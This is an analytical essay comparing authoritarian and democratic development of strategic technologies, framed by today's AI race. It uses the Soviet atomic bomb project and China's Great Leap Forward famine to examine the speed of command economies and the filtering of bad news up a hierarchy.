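# Do authoritarian states develop strategic technologies faster, and how does bad information make them fail?

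## The two claims and how to test them

Political scientists and economic historians have long asked whether dictatorships are better than democracies at developing powerful technologies, and examples for either answer are easy to find. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and then fell far behind in computers. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, a few years after a famine that its government had caused. Today the question is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), in which American and Chinese laboratories are the main competitors.

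Most of the argument rests on two claims. The speed claim is that an unaccountable government can decide sooner than a democracy and then commit more money, people and materials to a project than voters would accept. The information claim is that the same government frightens the people who work for it, so its leaders learn too late, or never, that the project is failing. Both claims can be true of the same state, and even of the same project. For example, a government might start a project two years before anyone else, then lose four years because nobody dared to report a faulty design.

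The speed claim has many current advocates when it comes to AI. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang calls China an "engineering state" with "the ability to concentrate resources to achieve monumental tasks". His best evidence is that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. Wang used to think this would win China the contest in the long run, but he has grown more doubtful. He says American laboratories lead by six to nine months and have about seven times as much compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. China's leadership makes the claim with fewer reservations. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's account of a leadership meeting on AI, reports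 that Xi Jinping urged full use of "the new structure for leveraging national capabilities", the party's name for mobilizing the whole country toward one goal.

Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, also puts open societies at a disadvantage, but in controlling AI. Gardels argues that the Communist Party can impose its will on AI systems and their makers, while no Western institution can. Even if this is right, we can't infer from it who will build the better system first.

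Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) recounts that many observers in the 1990s thought authoritarian governments could mobilise capital for early growth but could not innovate, partly because innovation depends on the open exchange of information that such governments suppress. That view is hard to defend in its original form now that China has entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, which it did in 2025. China's rise does not refute the information claim, which is narrower and concerns what leaders learn about their own projects, not whether their scientists can invent.

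### Regimes and projects

An authoritarian state is one in which voters cannot remove the rulers through competitive elections and no independent court or press can check them. In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz use elections alone as the test, and also count governments that won power fairly but later changed the rules to limit competition. The definition here includes courts and the press because bad news about a project can surface there without the ruler's permission.

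A personalist regime is an authoritarian state in which one leader has weakened the party, army and ministries that could check him. *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) lists the signs: the leader controls major appointments and promotions in the ruling party and the security services, commands those bodies personally, or created them. Muammar Qaddafi's Libya is one of its examples. In an institutionalised autocracy, by contrast, a party or an officer corps still constrains the leader. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) gives Mexico under its long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party as an example. Both papers describe China under Xi as moving towards personal rule.

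A strategic technology is one that governments expect to shift military or economic power between states. Governments apply the label freely because it brings money and attention. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) propose limiting it to assets whose large spillovers affect rivalry between states, and which firms or armed forces, left to themselves, would not handle in the country's best interest. A priority programme is a project with first claim on resources and direct access to the top leader. The access matters as much as the money because news passes through fewer people.

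Any kind of government can set up a priority programme, and many arguments from famous cases overlook this. A democracy ran the Manhattan Project, the centralised, secret and lavishly funded programme that built the American atomic bomb. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes this fast track as operating within existing law and under congressional oversight.

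Dictatorships often divide their efforts. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's AI policy observes that after the release of ChatGPT, Beijing worked to make compute and data more accessible nationwide "instead of placing key resources behind handpicked AGI champions" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at most mental work). Yang and Zhang point out that the leading Chinese firms in AI, batteries and electric vehicles are privately owned. Even Xinhua's official account, *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), describes an industry tailored to each province, though with national coordination.

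We need to separate a country's regime type from how a particular project is organised. If a centralised project in a democracy beats a scattered one in a dictatorship, we learn something about centralisation. To learn about dictatorship, we would have to compare similarly organised projects under different regimes, or show that dictators set up priority programmes more readily and stick with them longer.

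### How command saves time

A project may need a new industrial site, several thousand trained people and ten years of money. In a democracy, the ministers who want it must first persuade a legislature, and opponents can ask for hearings or go to court. A dictator and a few colleagues can approve it in an afternoon. Enow gives the example of a Chinese government that chooses an AI model for its surveillance system on Monday and has it running nationwide by Friday. The example makes the speed claim look stronger than it is, because the model already exists, whereas no government can order a discovery by a set date.

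Next comes the budget. The resources are no more plentiful in a dictatorship, and whatever the project gets, housing or farming or some other ministry loses. But the losers have no vote to withhold and no newspaper to complain in, and the project's director need not fight for his money again every year. (He does need the ruler to stay interested, which is its own kind of risk.)

The project then needs workers. A ruler can assign soldiers, prisoners or a whole year's engineering graduates to a remote site, while an elected government would usually have to attract them with wages. Conscripted labour is good at digging and building but less obviously good at design, and able people leave if the border is open. Wang notes that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and more compute.

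Authoritarian states can also command other inputs, such as data. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, says in The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* that firms in the United Arab Emirates have been able to train models on anonymised hospital data, which Western companies could obtain only after clearing many legal hurdles.

Secrecy protects all of this by keeping rivals from learning what is under way and the public from learning what it costs. Last, a dictator can tolerate losses that would stop a project elsewhere. He can pay for three competing designs at once. He can also save time by skipping safety margins and carrying on after an accident that would lead to a parliamentary inquiry in a democracy, though people die as a result.

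The time saved depends on what was causing the delay. If a project would take a democracy ten years, with three spent on permissions and budget disputes and seven on research and construction, removing the political delays saves three years. Extra money and labour can also shorten construction, but they help much less with a problem that nobody yet understands. The speed claim is therefore most plausible for large building projects with a known design. It is also more plausible in peacetime, because in war democracies also conscript, censor and spend without much debate.

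### Why bad news stops on its way up

An engineer whose engine has just failed on the test stand will hide the failure if he fears certain punishment now more than possible punishment later. Reporting it means losing his post, and perhaps his freedom, this week. If he hides it, somebody may find out in two years, but by then the next version may work, he may have moved to another job, or the minister who set the deadline may have fallen from power.

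The engineer stays silent if F > q × L, where F is the penalty for reporting, L is the penalty if someone later uncovers the concealment, and q is his estimate of the chance of that. If F is 10, L is 30 and q is one in four, he expects an average penalty of 7.5 for silence and 10 for honesty, so he stays silent even though the penalty for concealment is three times as heavy. A ruler who punishes failure equally hard whether the engineer confesses it or an inspector finds it makes F equal to L, and the engineer then does better by staying silent whenever discovery is less than certain. A ruler can encourage honesty by punishing honest reports lightly or by making detection likely. Terror alone does not help, because it raises both penalties together.

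Once the report reaches the engineer's superior, he is in much the same position, because he is now responsible for the failure too. He seldom needs to lie outright, since he can call the failure a delay, wait for one more test, or put the bad figure in an annex. Information filtering is this softening or loss of bad news as reports pass up through officials who fear blame.

Some information is lost even when officials have nothing to fear. An Econlib article on bureaucracy, which builds on a 1966 paper by the economist Anthony Downs, describes "information leakage", in which each layer summarises for the next and details are lost or garbled. Officials are also often wrong. Rogger and Somani, in *Hierarchy and Information*, compared public officials' estimates with objective data and found that 49 per cent were off by at least half of the true figure. Democracies can have long chains of command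 too. Light shows in *People on People on People* that Congress and successive presidents have added layer upon layer of management to the US federal government over half a century.

Even when officials usually report bad news, most of it can be lost on its way up. Suppose there are five levels of officials between the test stand and the leader, and each passes on 80% of the bad news it receives. Only about a third of the bad news (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) then reaches the leader.

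The lack of bad news is itself misleading. Suppose a leader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the project is failing, and then hears no bad news. If reports were perfect, he could conclude that it was not failing. With this reporting chain, the chance that it is failing is still about 40 per cent.

An independent check is a source of facts that does not depend on the people running the project, such as a physical test in front of outsiders, a rival team or a free press. The chain of officials alone misses 67 per cent of failures. If one independent check catches half of those, the leader hears of about 66 per cent of all failures instead of 33. To get the same result by improving the officials, he would have to raise each one's honesty from 80 to 92 per cent. Removing three of the five levels would also come close, since two levels at 80 per cent let through 64 per cent.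 A priority programme does roughly this when it gives the chief designer direct access to the leader, which is why such a programme can be well informed inside a badly informed state.

This all depends on the check being independent. An inspector who owes his job to the project's director will tend to keep quiet about the same failures as the director's staff, and then his check adds almost nothing. The 0.8 is also an invented number. In a real organisation it would vary by level and by kind of news, and officials might all become frank or fearful together.

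Authoritarian rule worsens these ordinary problems of hierarchy because honesty is riskier and information has fewer ways around the chain of command. Blattman and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Wintrobe's "dictator's dilemma", in which fear of reprisal leads people to censor themselves and so deprives the ruler of information he needs to survive. They argue that flattery does more damage when one man or a small group makes the decisions, though they do not think personalist regimes are necessarily more repressive than other autocracies. They add that such a man may also prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, a choice that economists have since modelled formally. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) treats an autocrat's survival as dependent on how he manages information both to and from himself. These two aims conflict, because a newspaper he has silenced to keep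 public order can no longer report that a reactor is badly built.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a dictatorship builds a weapon in four years and a democracy takes six. Before counting this as evidence for the speed claim, we need to know when each project started. A leader's approval, the first serious funding and the first laboratory work can be years apart. The end date is equally hard to define, because a weapon needs much more work after its first successful test before an army can rely on it.

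Next we have to count the money spent, what the rest of the country went without, and how many people died. We also have to account for copying. If the democracy spent three of its six years finding out whether the technology was possible, and the dictatorship began with stolen drawings or bought machines, the dictatorship's four years may well be the slower performance. Finally, we have to ask what would have happened if the state had acted differently. Private firms might have built the same thing without orders, or a less favoured design might have won if the state had not denied it resources.

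The information claim needs its own test because projects fail for many reasons. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) expect China to fall short because of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation, all of which can occur even when the leader is fully informed. To attribute a failure to filtering, one has to show that someone lower down knew about the problem, that the leader did not, and that he would have acted differently if he had, since some leaders continue despite knowing about the problem.

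Evidence of this kind is hard to get from authoritarian states. Geddes and colleagues warn that dictatorships make decisions in secret and in informal settings, publish less data than democracies, and deliberately falsify some of what they publish. Start dates and budgets often stay secret until archives open, which may never happen.

The choice of cases does even more harm, because nearly everyone argues from the best-known triumphs and the worst disasters, which are a biased sample. Geddes and colleagues note that dictatorships include both the world's fastest-growing countries and its most mismanaged economies. Blattman and colleagues find the same pattern in annual growth rates for 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, which vary much more among both kinds of autocracy than among democracies. Economic growth is a rough stand-in for success with technology, but if the results of technology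 projects vary at all similarly, famous cases will mislead us badly.

Suppose a thousand projects in democracies and a thousand in dictatorships have the same average result, and both sets of results follow a bell curve, but the dictatorships' results are spread twice as widely. If a triumph is a result more than two of the democracies' standard deviations above the average, about 23 of the democratic projects qualify and about 159 of the others. If a disaster is a result equally far below the average, there are about 23 and 159 disasters, respectively. Someone who studied only triumphs would conclude that dictatorships do better, and someone who studied only disasters would conclude that they do worse, even though the averages are equal.

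Publicity skews the sample further, because audits and newspapers expose a democracy's late and overpriced projects, while a dictatorship can hide its mediocre ones. Researchers can correct for this by listing all the attempts before looking at how they ended. A study of nuclear weapons, for example, would include every state that tried to build one, even those that quietly gave up after ten years.

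## 1939 to 1949: the race for the atomic bomb

At the end of 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium nucleus. Within months physicists in several countries saw that the reaction might sustain itself and explode. During the war the American, British, German and Soviet governments each had to decide whether to build a bomb. All four could draw on the same published physics, so their choices are easier to compare than most.

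An atomic bomb needs only kilograms of fissile material, but the material is very hard to make. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes huge plants. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in a reactor running on natural uranium. Chemists must then extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel. A few dozen good physicists can work out the theory of a bomb, but making the material takes an industry, so a government that can commandeer people and money ought to have an advantage.

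### The American and German programmes

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. The British government set up the MAUD committee, made up of six physicists, to check their work. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium, probably within two or three years. President Roosevelt heard the findings in October 1941 and told his advisers to explore the idea. The historian David Holloway gives this account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

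The US Army took over the work in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. Groves built plants for enriched uranium and plutonium at the same time because nobody knew which would be ready first. His scientists tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945. Congress paid for the project through Army appropriations whose purpose only a handful of members knew. War and secrecy gave a democratic government most of the freedoms that supposedly let dictatorships develop technology faster.

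Nazi Germany organised sooner but never made the bomb a priority programme. The army drafted the theorist Werner Heisenberg into its "uranium club" in September 1939, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, and by February 1940 he had finished a two-part report on getting energy from fission. By 1941 he had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but many years away, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to him. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked him in 1942 what resources he would need, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious and offered support only for a small reactor project. Holloway cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the whole German effort.

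Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. Thomas Powers argues that he knew how little material a bomb required and hid it from the regime. Peierls, who had been Heisenberg's assistant, said he was very bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and so never worked the problem through. Heisenberg's reaction to the news of Hiroshima fits ignorance or indifference better than concealment. As a prisoner in England, he did not at first believe that the bomb was nuclear, and he was still unclear about how much material one needed.

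Only Powers's version would make this a case of withheld information, and even then the motive would be conscience rather than fear. Germany's more obvious weakness was that it had no equivalent of the MAUD committee, whose job was to find out whether the key number was right. The regime had also driven away people who could have found the right number. Its supporters had mocked theoretical physics as "Jewish speculations" for years, and Peierls was doing his calculations in Birmingham because a Jewish physicist had no future in Hitler's Germany.

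### 1941 to 1945: good intelligence, little action

Soviet physicists were not far behind. In 1941 Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode, but the German invasion in June stopped them from publishing. Their government had shown little interest. When the chemist Nikolai Semenov wrote to a ministry in 1940 to urge work on a bomb, officials practically ignored him (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). Most Soviet experts thought practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 or 20 years away.

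In the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in London told Moscow that Britain had decided to build a bomb and passed on the MAUD findings. (Shamberg credits the diplomat Donald Maclean with the first message, while Holloway credits John Cairncross with the report itself.) Moscow did not act on the information. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a former intelligence officer as saying that Beria thought the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on work that had no future. The Independent reports that he once told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

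The agents had told the truth and their reports had reached the top, but the man who received them would not believe them. This failure was different from information filtering, but the two problems reinforce each other. An officer who hears a threat like Beria's has good reason to hold back the next report that is true but sounds incredible.

Other evidence puts Beria in a better light. The book review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* points out that he started the atomic espionage and in early 1942 was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans. Shamberg dates Beria's letter to 10 March 1942 and attributes the early disbelief to Stalin himself, who thought a bomb of such power impossible. Beria may have distrusted his agents but passed on their findings anyway, which would have been a sensible way to protect himself.

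Believing the spies would probably not have changed much in 1941 or 1942 either. German armies were driving on Moscow and then Stalingrad, and a weapon three years away was no help against them. Stalin authorised a research project on 28 September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov was soon in charge, but his laboratory still had only 74 employees in April 1944. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, reports that Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of uranium and began with 700 grams of powder. The abstract of a chapter by Holloway, in *Stalin and Intelligence*, calls Stalin "undoubtedly correct" to keep his distance from the spies' findings on the bomb.

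Stalin's distrust of his spies' reports is harder to excuse in 1945. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet agent at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and agents had reported a test planned for July. Yet in May, with Germany beaten, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. If Stalin had ordered an all-out effort when Beria took over the project at the end of 1944, it would have started about eight months earlier than it did. Eight months is a reasonable upper limit on the delay caused by disbelief, because before the end of 1944 Stalin had neither the ore nor the people to spare.

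### After 20 August 1945

The bombing of Hiroshima showed that the intelligence about an American atomic bomb was not disinformation. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that put Beria at the head of a Special Committee on the atomic bomb and created a directorate to build and run the plants. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused." In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, even though the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country.

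The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated in 1950 that up to 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway quotes, show more than 600,000. Only about 100,000 of them worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants, the plutonium centre and similar sites. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 300,000 were looking for uranium or mining it, two-thirds of them in Eastern Europe. Groves had needed far fewer miners because he could buy rich ore from the Belgian Congo. Comparing the two projects' costs in money would mean little, since the Soviet state set its own prices and did not have to pay much of the workforce a market wage.

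The Soviet state expanded uranium mining quickly by forcing people to work in the mines. Medvedev explains that nobody would volunteer to work in the Central Asian deserts, where donkeys carried ore down mountain paths, and that the Soviet uranium industry employed only 500 people at the end of 1944. That December, Stalin gave the mines to Beria's police. They sent deported Crimean Tatars and picked out prisoners who had been geologists, chemists or miners, and by August 1945 they had 2,295 prisoners at work. The mining combine processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore by the end of that year and 176,000 tonnes in 1947. The plutonium complex at Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals held 20,376 prisoners by the end of 1947, and the camp at the weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, held more than 10,000. To keep these places secret, the police deported many prisoners who had served their sentences to the far north-east.

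Soviet conquests also gave the bomb project much of its early uranium. A Soviet search party found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that it saved him a year on his first reactor. Most of the uranium that went into the first plutonium-producing reactor in 1948 came from captured stocks or from mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia, where nearly 50,000 German prisoners of war were working that year.

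That reactor nearly stopped the project. It started in June 1948, and within about five months the aluminium tubes holding the fuel had corroded so badly that water was leaking into the graphite around them. The engineers shut it down on 20 January 1949. The safe way to unload it was to drop the uranium through the bottom into a pool, as designed, but this would have damaged many of the fuel blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium for a second load. Beria, Kurchatov and two senior managers chose to have workers lift the blocks out from above and sort them by hand for reuse. The work took 39 days and involved 39,000 blocks. The chief engineer, quoted by Medvedev, recalled that all the men at the site took part, including thousands of prisoners. Kurchatov went in himself and received a dose of radiation that probably shortened his life.

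While the complex was starting plutonium production, doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 of its workers, and nobody kept figures for prisoners. Waste poured into the Techa river, and villagers kept drinking from it because a warning would have revealed the site. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (Holloway, 2004), a review of the first detailed account of these plants, also connects the haste with the harm to workers and the land. A dictator's freedom to carry on after an accident did save time here, but workers, prisoners and villagers fairly clearly suffered for it.

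### What the spies supplied

The first Soviet bomb copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Fuchs told Kurchatov's team that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously so often that a simple bomb, which fires two pieces together, would not work properly. The team could not yet have measured this because it had no plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives placed all around a core squeeze it inwards. Fuchs also supplied a sketch of the device and its dimensions. In a note to a superior, Kurchatov wrote that espionage had allowed his scientists to bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

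Holloway estimated in his 1994 book, according to Carnegie Quarterly, that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the spies saved it between one and a half and three years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) gives six months to two years. Holloway's earlier date looks reasonable because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Even the simpler uranium bomb, which needs no implosion, could hardly have come sooner unless Kurchatov had put more effort into enrichment.

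Even with stolen drawings, the Soviet Union still had to mine ore and purify graphite. Khariton's group also had to check the drawings because it could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

### Western forecasts

Hardly anyone in Washington expected a Soviet bomb as early as 1949. According to War on the Rocks, Groves thought it would take 20 years, because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the scientists, and President Truman thought it would never happen. CIA analysts came closer, but their forecasts did not improve over time. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), they predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible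 one. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before Truman announced the Soviet test.

The analysts had good evidence to the contrary. In early 1947, a source inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts set this aside because pre-war geological surveys had shown too little ore in the Soviet Union. They also based their timetable on American experience. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to the president,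 explicitly used the American, British and Canadian record to project Soviet progress.

The CIA analysts disbelieved a factory source because of a geological survey, though no one had threatened to put them in a cellar. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they may have trusted hard data over reports from secret agents, and he also cites a colleague of theirs who blamed hubris. Beria had disbelieved his agents because he saw traps everywhere. Since analysts in a democracy made a similar mistake, we should not blame all of Beria's error on the regime he served.

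### Why bad news got through

Beria's project was behind schedule for most of its life. Kurchatov had promised bombs in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet the date. Stalin also heard about the reactor failure in 1949. Frightened officials tend to soften such reports, and these officials had more to fear than most, but several things made honesty easier.

Hiroshima mattered most because it proved that an atomic bomb could work. Scientists on an untried project may have to report that the whole idea is wrong, which condemns everyone who backed it. After August 1945, Soviet scientists no longer faced that risk. Any setback only delayed a weapon that was known to work, and they could report a delay and survive.

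The second was that the project would end in a test, on a date everyone knew, and witnesses would see whether the bomb exploded. An official who hides a poor harvest may never be exposed, but in the bomb project the chance that someone would uncover a concealment (q in the engineer's calculation) was close to one. Keeping quiet about a problem could delay its discovery by only a few months.

Beria had trouble judging the physical evidence. In late 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was running. When another physicist showed him a piece of plutonium and invited him to feel its warmth, Beria objected that someone might have heated it. The physicist replied that he could stay all night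 and see that it did not cool down. Beria had a better method at the 1949 test, where he had stationed a physicist who had watched the American tests in the Pacific in 1946. He asked him whether the explosion looked the same. Stalin had placed his own man at the site, as Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts, and already knew the result when Beria telephoned.

Kurchatov also used the stolen data to check his scientists' work. He could not tell most of them where his suggestions came from, so they worked through the problems themselves, and he could compare their answers with the American ones. For the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, the government used two teams. Holloway explains that Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information on the American design and that a group under Igor Tamm, which included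 Andrei Sakharov, did not. The information was misleading, and Zeldovich's group copied its error. Tamm's group checked Zeldovich's calculations and found that the design would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different one, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

Finally, the chain of command was short. Kurchatov met Stalin in person, Beria answered directly to Stalin, and every plant had a secret-police officer who reported to Beria outside the normal chain. A good deal of the information these officers received was worthless. One officer told Khariton at a banquet that he received many letters denouncing Khariton and believed none of them.

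Even so, the scientists may not have felt safe. According to a famous story, Beria drew up a list of punishments in case the test failed, then, after it succeeded, gave the highest honours to those he had marked for execution. The New York Review of Books treats the list as fact, but Holloway says nobody has found it and doubts that it existed. He thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Beria protected them while they were useful, and he would judge their usefulness by the test.

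### Genetics and physics

In August 1948, a year before its first atomic test, the Soviet Union suppressed genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the genetics taught elsewhere and held that plants could pass on traits acquired from their environment. A session of the agricultural academy made his doctrine official, and biologists who argued against it risked demotion or prison. The country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had starved to death in prison in 1943.

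Physics was open to a similar attack. Party philosophers had long denounced relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning that they made reality depend on the mind. According to Pechenkin, institutions everywhere held meetings after the 1948 session and had to identify their own idealists. TIME reported soon afterwards that physicists, whom the state had left alone while it needed a bomb, were being made to conform too. But no physicist gained the kind of power over physics that Lysenko had over biology, and nobody banned quantum mechanics.

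*The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues that the bomb protected Soviet physics from political attack. The best-known evidence is a story from Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy. Beria reportedly suggested a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. The story is second-hand, and physicists had a motive to repeat it.

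The evidence about individual scientists is firmer. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, openly defended genetics against Lysenko, and a party commission came to investigate. Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. "You really need him?" Beria asked, and left Altshuler alone. Jewish physicists on the project also kept their posts during Stalin's last antisemitic campaign. This protection covered only people who were useful and did as Beria wished. Kapitsa, one of the country's most eminent physicists, lost his place in the project after criticising Beria.

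Whether the bomb saved physics as a whole is less certain. Physics had already survived an attack by the philosophers in the 1930s, before there was a bomb to protect it. The New York Review of Books attributes this to brave physicists and the lack of an ambitious charlatan among them. Ichikawa uses declassified documents in *Soviet Physicists during the War* to argue that the later dispute had as much to do with jealousy and wartime grievances as with doctrine. Kojevnikov (1996) describes these disputes in *President of Stalin's Academy* as political rituals with fixed rules and outcomes that were not decided in advance. If he is right, we can't assume that physics would have been suppressed as genetics was without the bomb. The bomb probably helped, and the Altshuler case shows how, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

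Still, physicists had a better check on false claims than geneticists did, because they could point to a test that their critics would fail. Geneticists had no test as quick or as public. Harvests also depend on the weather, so Lysenko's supporters could always blame a poor one on something other than his theory.

### Speed or imitation?

How fast the Soviet project looks depends on where one starts the clock.

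| Months to first test, counting from | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first approval (October 1941; September 1942) | 45 | 83 |
| Start of the full-scale programme (August 1942; August 1945) | 35 | 48 |
| First chain reaction in a reactor (December 1942; December 1946) | 31 | 32 |

The Soviet Union was not faster on any of these measures, although it had a proven design and the United States did not. But it began with a ruined economy and almost no uranium, while the United States had the largest industry in the world, safe from bombing. Matching the American pace from first reactor to first bomb in those conditions took extraordinary mobilisation, and it is hard to see how Stalin could have achieved it with free labour and a free press.

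Britain makes a better comparison, since it was also following a proven path. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the plutonium bomb first-hand. Their government decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, five years and nine months later. The Soviet Union took four years. Britain spent far less, so the gap reflects priorities as well as the type of regime, but the ability to set priorities without consulting anyone is one reason dictators are said to be faster. Imitation alone can't explain the Soviet result, because most of the states that later tried to build a bomb took longer, even though they also knew it could be done.

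The Soviet Union had less to copy when it developed the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did not act until Truman announced an American programme at the end of January 1950. Stalin signed the decrees within a month. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded Sakharov's smaller, less powerful design in August 1953, and tested a true equivalent of the American device in November 1955, three years after the American test. The scientists were as good as before and the state still put the work first, but this time they had been misled by information from espionage.

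Command therefore seems to have helped Stalin build mines, reactors and closed cities faster, but to have helped much less in finding out what to build. Much of his success in catching up came from letting the Americans make the expensive discoveries first. Distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, is attractive for the same reason.

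## 1955 to 1970: famine and the atomic bomb in Mao's China

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party through both the deadliest famine on record and one of the fastest hydrogen bomb projects. In 1960, millions of peasants were starving while physicists under the same party were working out how to build an atomic bomb. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the type of regime can't explain why farm policy failed and the bomb projects succeeded.

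### From targets to famine

In November 1957 Mao announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in 15 years. To achieve this, he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, which merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into industry. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he first dealt with doubters. At a series of party conferences in 1958, he made Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, the chief economic planner, confess to excessive caution. He promoted enthusiasts, and some provincial leaders who hesitated lost their posts.

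Lower officials had already been warned about speaking out. In 1957 the party began its Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that people were branded mainly for criticizing official policy, especially grain policy.

On 8 June 1958 village officials in a Henan commune claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare, close to today's world record. By late September officials in Qinghai had claimed more than four times as much, and Guangdong had reported 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. People called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. Meanwhile many communes were lowering their real yields by sowing seed far too densely, partly because of Lysenko's theories.

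Senior leaders knew that some of the figures were invented and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was about 425 million tonnes after a discount for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The actual figure was about 200 million. No uniform discount could have worked, because Shandong had claimed four times its real harvest and Jilin only 13 per cent more than its own. The statistics bureau was no help either, because its local offices answered to local party leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial bureau heads to report whatever pleased those leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

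The government then acted as if the harvest had doubled. Mao proposed resting some of the land, and in 1959 farmers sowed about 10 per cent less land with grain. China exported a net 4.2 million tonnes of grain that year, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Procurement, the grain that farmers had to sell to the state, now depended on forecasts of output, so officials who had claimed huge harvests had to deliver a share of what they had claimed. The state took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, from a harvest 13 per cent smaller, according to He and Wu. When officials could not find the grain, they accused peasants of hiding it, searched their homes and denied them rations.

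Steel followed a similar course. Mao wanted 10.7 million tonnes in 1958, twice the previous year's output, and local officials put tens of millions of people to work at small furnaces in villages and courtyards. Families handed over pots and tools as scrap, and crops rotted because too few people were free to harvest them. Officials reported about 11 million tonnes, but roughly 3 million of that came from the small furnaces, and most of the small-furnace steel was too impure for industry to use. In August 1959 the government dropped those 3 million tonnes from the official total.

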